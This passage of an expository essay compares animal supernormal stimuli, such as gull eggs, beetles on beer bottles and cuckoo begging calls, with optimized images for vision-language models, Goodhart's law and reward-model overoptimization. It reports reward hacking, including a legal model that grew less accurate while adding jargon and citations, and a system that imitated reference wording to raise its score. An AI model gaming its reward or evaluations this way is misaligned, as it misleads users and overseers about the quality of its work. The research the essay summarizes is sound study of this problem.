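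The frontal face area again responded more strongly to synthetic images in a second session, in which Gu and colleagues fitted a model to each participant. Individual models make sense because the correlation between two participants' responses to the same pictures ranged only from 0 to 0.35. The repeated result is less likely to be due to chance, but with six participants and a generator limited to realistic pictures, it is still weak evidence for an advantage beyond natural images.

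These results don't contradict the much larger advantage that Bladon and Bent predicted for the main face area, because their search was freer and their comparison weaker. Bladon and Bent also caution that a high score in the model doesn't mean the model treats the picture as a face in any everyday sense. Even if a brain region responded more strongly to a synthetic face in the scanner, the person might not look at it longer or recognize it faster.

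### Images optimized for a model's choices

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and replies in text, so researchers can ask it to choose between two pictures, much as Baerends's group had gulls choose between two eggs. They can then search for pictures that the model will choose, regardless of which neurons produce that choice.

In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) did this for four tasks, starting with 100 pictures for each: buying a product, choosing a house, screening job candidates and finding a hotel. In their own method, a vision-language model acts as three judges, who compare two edited versions of a picture. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and the program discards any vote that changes with the order, a precaution much like Noble and Lehrman's swapping of clutches. The program then uses the judges' comments to rewrite the editing instructions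 for the losing version, and compares the best new version with the winner. It stops when the votes are nearly even.

The edits could change the background, lighting or framing but had to leave the object recognizable. They significantly raised the chance that nine advanced models would choose the picture, and they also shifted people's choices in online experiments with 154 participants. Measuring a preference between two things is closer to the egg experiments than measuring a category label. But each edited picture was compared with its own original. An edited photograph of a hotel room may beat the original and still lose to the best hotel photograph available. Similarly, making pictures of eggs more attractive in this way would show that the edits matter, but not that any of the edited pictures was supernormal.

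A closer match comes from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues. They optimized images to be chosen, with no requirement that the images look like anything. As they explain in Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, a Fortune article, the only thing they optimized was the model's answer to which of two options it preferred. From many such answers, they estimated a scale of preference. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical critique, describes the scale as Thurstonian, which means that each option has an average value $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The chance of choosing A over B is then

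$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns the standardized gap into a probability between 0 and 1. With invented values of 4.5 and 3 for the averages and 1 for both spreads, the model would choose A about 86% of the time.

The search started from noise and adjusted pixels by gradient ascent. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a blog summary of the paper, reports that with one large model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the image's score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image around step 75 and levelled off near 4.5 by step 500. It also reports that the finished images ranked above at least 97% of 644 written descriptions, including "cancer is cured".

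The team then tested repeated choice. A model had four options that looked alike. Each led to pictures from a different pool: optimized to be preferred, good natural, poor natural, or optimized to be avoided. After trying each option once, the model could choose freely. By the blog's figures, the option with the preferred optimized images received this share of choices over 100 rounds:

| Model | Share of choices | Expected by chance |
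|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% | 25% |

Every share is above half, so each model chose the optimized images more often than the good natural ones. This experiment comes closer than any other with optimized images to the herring gull's choice between a green dummy and a real egg. If the figures are right, the experiment meets the basic requirement for a behavioural counterpart to a supernormal stimulus in an artificial system. The experiments on people described above don't meet it, because they either measured a changed judgement or lacked a comparison with the best natural alternative.

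The result has a weakness that the gull experiments lacked. The model's choice of "A" comes from the output neuron for that letter, so a search that raises the chance of choosing A is still partly a search on one neuron. The repeated test also resembles the search task, since an image succeeds in both by making the model select it, so effects on other outputs are more informative. The model's rating of its own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, according to the blog, and its free writing became more positive. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming barely changed, so the images had not simply confused it.

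Other behaviour changed less. When the team offered preferred images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests, compliance usually rose by less than 5 percentage points and seldom by more than 10. An image that largely determines one kind of choice may therefore have little effect on another, as with colour in grayling butterflies.

Williams objects that this line of research doesn't separate pleasure from preference, value judgements or role-play. A model might choose what people would expect a helpful assistant to like. The Center for AI Safety treats agreement between its measures as evidence of something they share, but across 42 models the average correlation between self-ratings and choices was only 0.47. In twelve models, the team could predict choices from internal activity almost as well as from a model fitted to the choices themselves, with 82.9% accuracy against 84.6%. This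 shows that the network contains information about its choices, but not that this information works as pleasure does in an animal. Williams's objection matters less for the comparison with supernormal stimuli, because ethologists didn't need to know whether a gull enjoyed sitting on a large egg.

It is harder to say what the images exaggerate. People see coloured noise, while the models describe kittens, pandas, smiling faces and gardens. Those descriptions suggest that the images activate detectors for pleasant things, but they could be as wrong as a confident label on a fooling image. The blog also reports that an image optimized for one model has little or no effect on another. By contrast, counterparts of Tinbergen's red rod work on several gull species. If the noise images exaggerated features that all these models use to recognize kittens, they should transfer between models at least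 as well as the rods do between species.

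## What does the analogy show about exploiting a proxy?

A gull's attraction to large, speckled objects is a proxy for the presence of its eggs, and a high activation in a network's baseball neuron is a proxy for the presence of a baseball. Both proxies are reliable for the usual kinds of objects. But searching hard for whatever raises the output may turn up a plaster egg, or red stitching without a ball.

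### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it in order to control something. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that the phrase covers four different failures:

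- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also chooses lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: choosing high scores leads into a range where the proxy and the goal no longer go together as they did before.
- Causal: the person using the proxy acts in a way that breaks its link with the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything.
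- Adversarial: an agent with different goals breaks the link.

The giant egg is an extremal case. If Staddon is right, selection has never acted on the gull's preference for larger objects at twice the normal length. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, in which a simple rule fits the observed range but not the region beyond it. Gulls also retrieve plaster eggs of normal size, which contain no chick either. Exaggeration explains why a gull prefers the giant dummy to a real egg, but choosing a dummy of any size over a real egg would be a mistake.

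A fooling image that a researcher breeds to study a network is also an extremal case, but it becomes adversarial if someone uses it to get past a filter. The categories overlap because "extremal" describes where the proxy fails and "adversarial" describes who makes it fail. Manheim and Garrabrant note that an adversary may work by causing extremal effects. A parasite that exploits its host's feeding behaviour is an adversary in this sense, whether or not its signals are extreme.

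Goodhart effects also differ in how much harm they do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the proxy's largest errors. If very large errors are common enough to give the error distribution a long tail, optimizing the proxy can work against the goal.

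*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a rare error can matter. In it, an AI system answers a question in one of three ways, and the proxy score is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature.

| Answer | How often the system gives it | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
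| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

For ordinary outputs the proxy looks good, with a correlation of about 0.88 between score and acceptability. But the worst answer has the highest score. Suppose a program now draws several answers and keeps the one that scores best:

| Answers drawn | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
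| 200 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The program usually finds A with four draws but almost always finds C with 200. The same proxy that helps a mild search therefore ruins a strong one, and its accuracy on ordinary answers does little to predict this failure.

### Bottles that nobody designed for beetles

An experimenter deliberately puts pressure on an animal's detector, but only during the study. Baerends's gulls only chose between eggs, while his group searched for eggs the gulls would prefer. An object that nobody made for the purpose can also put pressure on a detector.

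In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles at Dongara in Western Australia (Australian Geographic, *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*). The females are large, golden brown and covered in dimples. The bottles were also brown, with small bumps near the base. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Gwynne and Rentz suggest that the colour and the reflections from the bumps attracted the males.

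They also ran a small test, which KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) describes. They put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers moved them. One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

The males were strikingly persistent, but they had no female to choose instead. The test therefore shows that they accepted the bottles, but not that they preferred them to females, so the bottle may or may not have been a supernormal stimulus. Many retellings of the egg experiments also describe acceptance without showing a preference.

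Accounts of the damage differ. Rentz recalls in an interview in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* that ants dragged beetles off the bottles and that pieces of many beetles lay around some of the bottles. Gwynne points out that mating errors usually do males little harm because sperm takes little energy to produce. Mitchell (2016) reports that the habit probably affected reproduction but that the species' survival was not thought to be at risk. KUNC claims that brewers removed the bumps to save the beetles and that beetle life then returned to normal, but it gives no source.

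The bottles resemble female beetles by chance, and attracting more beetles doesn't lead to more attractive bottles. Brewers choose the shape for other reasons, and the beetles' response doesn't affect how many bottles brewers make.

### Lures and begging calls

When a rival benefits from an animal's response, the rival's evolution can act as a search for stimuli that trigger it. A predator whose lure attracts more prey tends to leave more offspring, some of which inherit the lure with variations. This resembles the genetic search for images that excite a neuron, where new images take the place of offspring.

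Haddock and Dunn (2015), in *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, tested whether the jellyfish *Olindias formosus* lures prey with fluorescent patches near its tentacle tips. The patches absorb blue light and give off green, so they stand out in shallow water where most of the remaining light is blue. They put young rockfish behind a clear barrier and showed them a live jellyfish, a white dome of similar size and shape without tentacles, or nothing. They repeated this under blue, yellow and white light, with 17 trials for each combination.

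Under blue light, the fish struck at the barrier nearly seven times as often when the jellyfish was present as when they saw the dome or nothing. Under yellow or white light, the jellyfish made no significant difference, although its tentacles were still there. This is good evidence that the visible glow attracts the fish. The statistics are less certain than they look, because only ten fish were used in the 153 trials and the analysis treated the trials as independent.

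Haddock and Dunn call the glow a supernormal stimulus, but they didn't compare it with real prey. The barrier also prevented captures, so the experiment measured the fishes' interest but couldn't show whether the glow helped the jellyfish feed. The researchers also shone a green laser at the bottom on coral reefs. By day, wrasses and goatfish chased the spot for many minutes. At night, when the beam was much brighter against the dark, fish fled from it, and some leapt out of the water. A rival that kept making its lure brighter might therefore frighten its prey away.

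The common cuckoo exploits parental care instead of hunger. A cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs or young out of the nest, so the hosts raise only the cuckoo, which needs about as much food as a whole brood of their own chicks. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, found that a chick's large size alone does not make reed warblers bring that much food. When they put a single blackbird or song thrush chick in a nest, the warblers fed it too little. When they played cuckoo calls beside ordinary broods, the parents brought more food. Recorded calls of a whole warbler brood also had this effect, but the call of a single warbler chick did not.

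Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, explained why the cuckoo chick has to call so much. Reed warblers adjust their feeding effort to both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth, so it compensates by calling more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four warbler chicks adds 1 to the parents' effort with its mouth and 1 with its calls, for a total of 8. If the cuckoo's large mouth counts as 2, its calls must count as 6 to reach the same total, compared with 4 for the calls of the whole warbler brood.

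The cuckoo chick's calls are a supernormal stimulus compared with those of one warbler chick, but not compared with those of a whole brood. The parents work as hard as they would for a normal brood, and the cuckoo gets all the food. A rival can therefore exploit a proxy without pushing the response beyond its natural range, by producing the usual signal when what it normally indicates is absent.

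The cuckoo chick's bright red mouth also looks like an obvious exaggeration to people, but the colour had no supernormal effect on host birds in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo* (1999). Noble and colleagues reddened the mouths of the hosts' own chicks, and robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave them no more food than other chicks.

#### Barn swallows that fed less

Cuckoo calls don't make every bird feed its nestlings more. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played recordings beside barn swallow nests in north-eastern China, where the species is an occasional cuckoo host. For an hour at a time, the parents heard swallow chicks, cuckoo chicks from reed warbler nests, a cuckoo chick from a swallow nest, or nothing extra. The team had expected the cuckoo calls to increase feeding.

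Males fed their chicks less often during both kinds of cuckoo call than during swallow calls or silence. Females fed less only during the calls of cuckoos from reed warbler nests. Tian and colleagues conclude that the cuckoo's calls suit its main hosts and are not a universal signal. But they also cite contrary evidence. Red-winged blackbirds, which live in the Americas, fed more in response to cuckoo calls, and even great tits fed more in response to the calls of another parasite, the shiny cowbird, which doesn't parasitize them.

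The swallow experiment is good evidence that cuckoo calls didn't raise feeding, but weaker evidence that they lowered it, because each comparison has a weakness. The cuckoo recordings were quieter than the swallow recordings, by about 3.5 decibels in one case and 6.3 (roughly half the sound pressure) in the other. Loudness can't explain why males fed less during cuckoo calls than in silence, but the silent hour always came first, so later disturbance might have contributed. The calls from the swallow nest also came from a single chick, recorded on a phone.

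### Why rivals don't win without limit

A host that resists parasites saves its brood when a parasite is present, but may reject its own young when none is. If $p$ is the share of nests with a parasite, $B$ the benefit of resisting in those nests and $C$ the average cost of resisting in the others, selection favours resistance when

$$p\,B > (1-p)\,C$$

Tian and colleagues report that cuckoos had parasitized 62 of 373 Oriental reed warbler nests (16.6%) at their site. At that rate, selection favours resistance if $B$ is more than about five times $C$. An earlier survey of 349 swallow nests had found no cuckoos, and in later years the team saw one case a year in a nearby village. If one nest in 350 had a cuckoo, $B$ would have to be more than 349 times $C$. The swallows' weak response to cuckoo calls is therefore unlikely to be a defence that evolved there against cuckoo chicks. The calls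 may simply not match what swallows respond to.

The beetles' acceptance of bottles as mates fits the same formula. A male that refused every imperfect female would miss real chances to mate, and bottles did not exist for most of the species' history.

Hosts evolve defences when parasites are common and harmful. *Nest desertion as an anti-parasitism strategy in hosts* says that most cuckoo hosts are small songbirds that have evolved the ability to recognize and reject foreign eggs. If an egg is too large or too similar to their own to throw out, some abandon the nest. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) notes that rejection also has disadvantages for hosts, so a species that accepts parasites may not have evolved a defence yet or may be better off without one. Hosts may also accept a parasite because it would otherwise destroy their nest. *Coevolutionary interactions between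 farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2016) examines this "mafia" hypothesis with a mathematical model.

Signalling also has drawbacks for the sender. Begging uses energy and may attract predators. A chick that begs too much also takes food from siblings that share its genes. A cuckoo chick has no relatives in the nest, so it has less reason than the host's own young to limit its begging.

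Retraining a network on the images that fooled it resembles this counter-selection, because in both cases mistakes on misleading objects change the detector. Nguyen and colleagues found that they could still breed new fooling images after each round of retraining. Parasites likewise respond to a host's defences. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* (Xu, Servedio and colleagues, 2023) reports that when hosts learn, parasites evolve eggs that mimic the host's more closely, and hosts become stricter about which eggs they accept. Some parasites adjust within one lifetime. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes chicks of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo that begin with calls like those of their usual host, the superb fairy-wren. When researchers moved some to the nests of another species, the chicks gradually changed their calls to match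 those of its young.

The comparison is limited because an engineer knows the correct label of each fooling image and can add thousands of them to the training set at once, whereas a host species adapts only through the broods it loses. Mimicry also poses a problem that retraining can't always solve. As hosts become stricter, the cuckoo eggs they still accept look increasingly like their own. A host couldn't tell a perfect copy from its own egg by appearance, even though the copy would hatch into a cuckoo. Better detection can exclude crude exaggerations, but it can't make an egg's appearance a reliable sign of the chick inside if a cuckoo can copy that appearance exactly.

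### Reward models

Engineers train AI systems using a similar proxy called a reward model. This network scores a system's answers, usually after learning to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. When this goes too far, researchers call it overoptimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect with language models of the GPT-3 generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90% of these pairs. They then optimized answers for a small model's score and checked how the gold model scored the same answers.

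They used two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the system writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, as in the three-answer example. In reinforcement learning, the system changes its weights to produce high-scoring answers more often. With both, the gold score rose at first and then fell, although the small model's score went on rising. For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed

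$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

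Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked after more optimization. The size of the system being trained had little effect on where the score peaked, though the comparison covered only two sizes.

Simple noise could not have produced the fall. If a proxy is the true score plus well-behaved noise, and both vary equally, an answer that scores 3 points above average on the proxy has an expected true score 1.5 points above average, so a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, though they inferred this from the shape of the curve and did not test it directly. They give the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keeps rewarding length when it no longer helps. This is the same pattern as the rising detector in the tail example.

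Gao and colleagues' "true" score also came from a model, so the curves show how one network's score diverges from another's, and people might have disagreed with both. They did not expect their systems to be capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that the formulas might break down for more capable systems.

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a system directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Judged by GPT-4, the answers got better at first and worse later, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Smaller systems relied more on simple features such as length. Penalizing length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so correcting one exaggerated feature doesn't necessarily stop a system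 from exploiting the rest of the proxy.

#### Evidence from 2026

*Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model during training on legal questions. At three early points in a run of 476 steps, the researchers measured its accuracy on 84 questions that they had kept out of training:

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy | "Confidence Theater Score" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% | 0.890 |
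| 30 | −0.342 | 44% | 0.916 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% | 0.937 |

The last column measures how lawyerly an answer looks. With only 84 questions, the fall from 50% to 44% is a difference of five answers and could be chance. A comparison on 320 questions, before and after training, is much more convincing. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 questions going from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, while citations and legal jargon increased and answers grew by 86 words. The model had come to exaggerate features that usually accompany careful legal work. The subtitle includes the phrase "strategic abstention", so some of the lost accuracy may come from answers that avoid a firm conclusion.

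Accuracy fell from each checkpoint to the next, though it could have risen before step 15. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a rise and then a fall. A proxy that scores every answer 10 points too high still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Other proxies lead to immediate decline, or to decline followed by improvement. The outcome depends on whether the search favours answers that the proxy gets wrong.

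Sometimes the true quality doesn't change at all. The same paper cites Wahi (2026), in which an altered prompt raised the agreement between a system's stated reasons and the reference reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system did this by imitating the wording and became no more precise at identifying defects. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, this is the weak form of Goodhart's law, whereas the legal model shows the strong form.

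Engineers can train a new reward model on fresh human judgements as the system changes, much as a host population meets each new generation of parasites. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would raise the final gold score by

$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

The benefit grows logarithmically, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization, but by less each time.

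### Who does the searching

The reward model corresponds to the host bird, because both give a response that something else can exploit. The language model being trained corresponds to the line of cuckoos, whose calls change over generations according to how much food they bring. Neither a cuckoo chick nor a language model has to intend to deceive anyone to exploit that response, because selection and training keep whatever scored well.

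The gull with the giant egg is a poor model for the system in training. It responds to an object that someone has put beside its nest, and it doesn't look for objects that would excite its egg detector more. A beetle on a bottle isn't trying to raise its own score either. These cases show how a detector can fail, but not how an AI system would behave if it understood what its reward model was measuring and set out to exploit it.

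Parasites are a closer match, but a cuckoo gains offspring while its host loses out, and the 2022 experiments have no clear counterpart to that conflict of interest. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the reward model, so their curves don't cover active manipulation either.

The animal cases add evidence about the harm that defences can do. A host may tolerate a parasite for many generations because resisting would harm it more, and the same reasoning applies to keeping a reward model when a stricter version would reject too many good answers. The animal cases include nothing like the 2022 curves. To produce such curves, researchers would have to exaggerate a begging call in steps and measure, at each step, both how often the parents brought food and how many of their own chicks survived.
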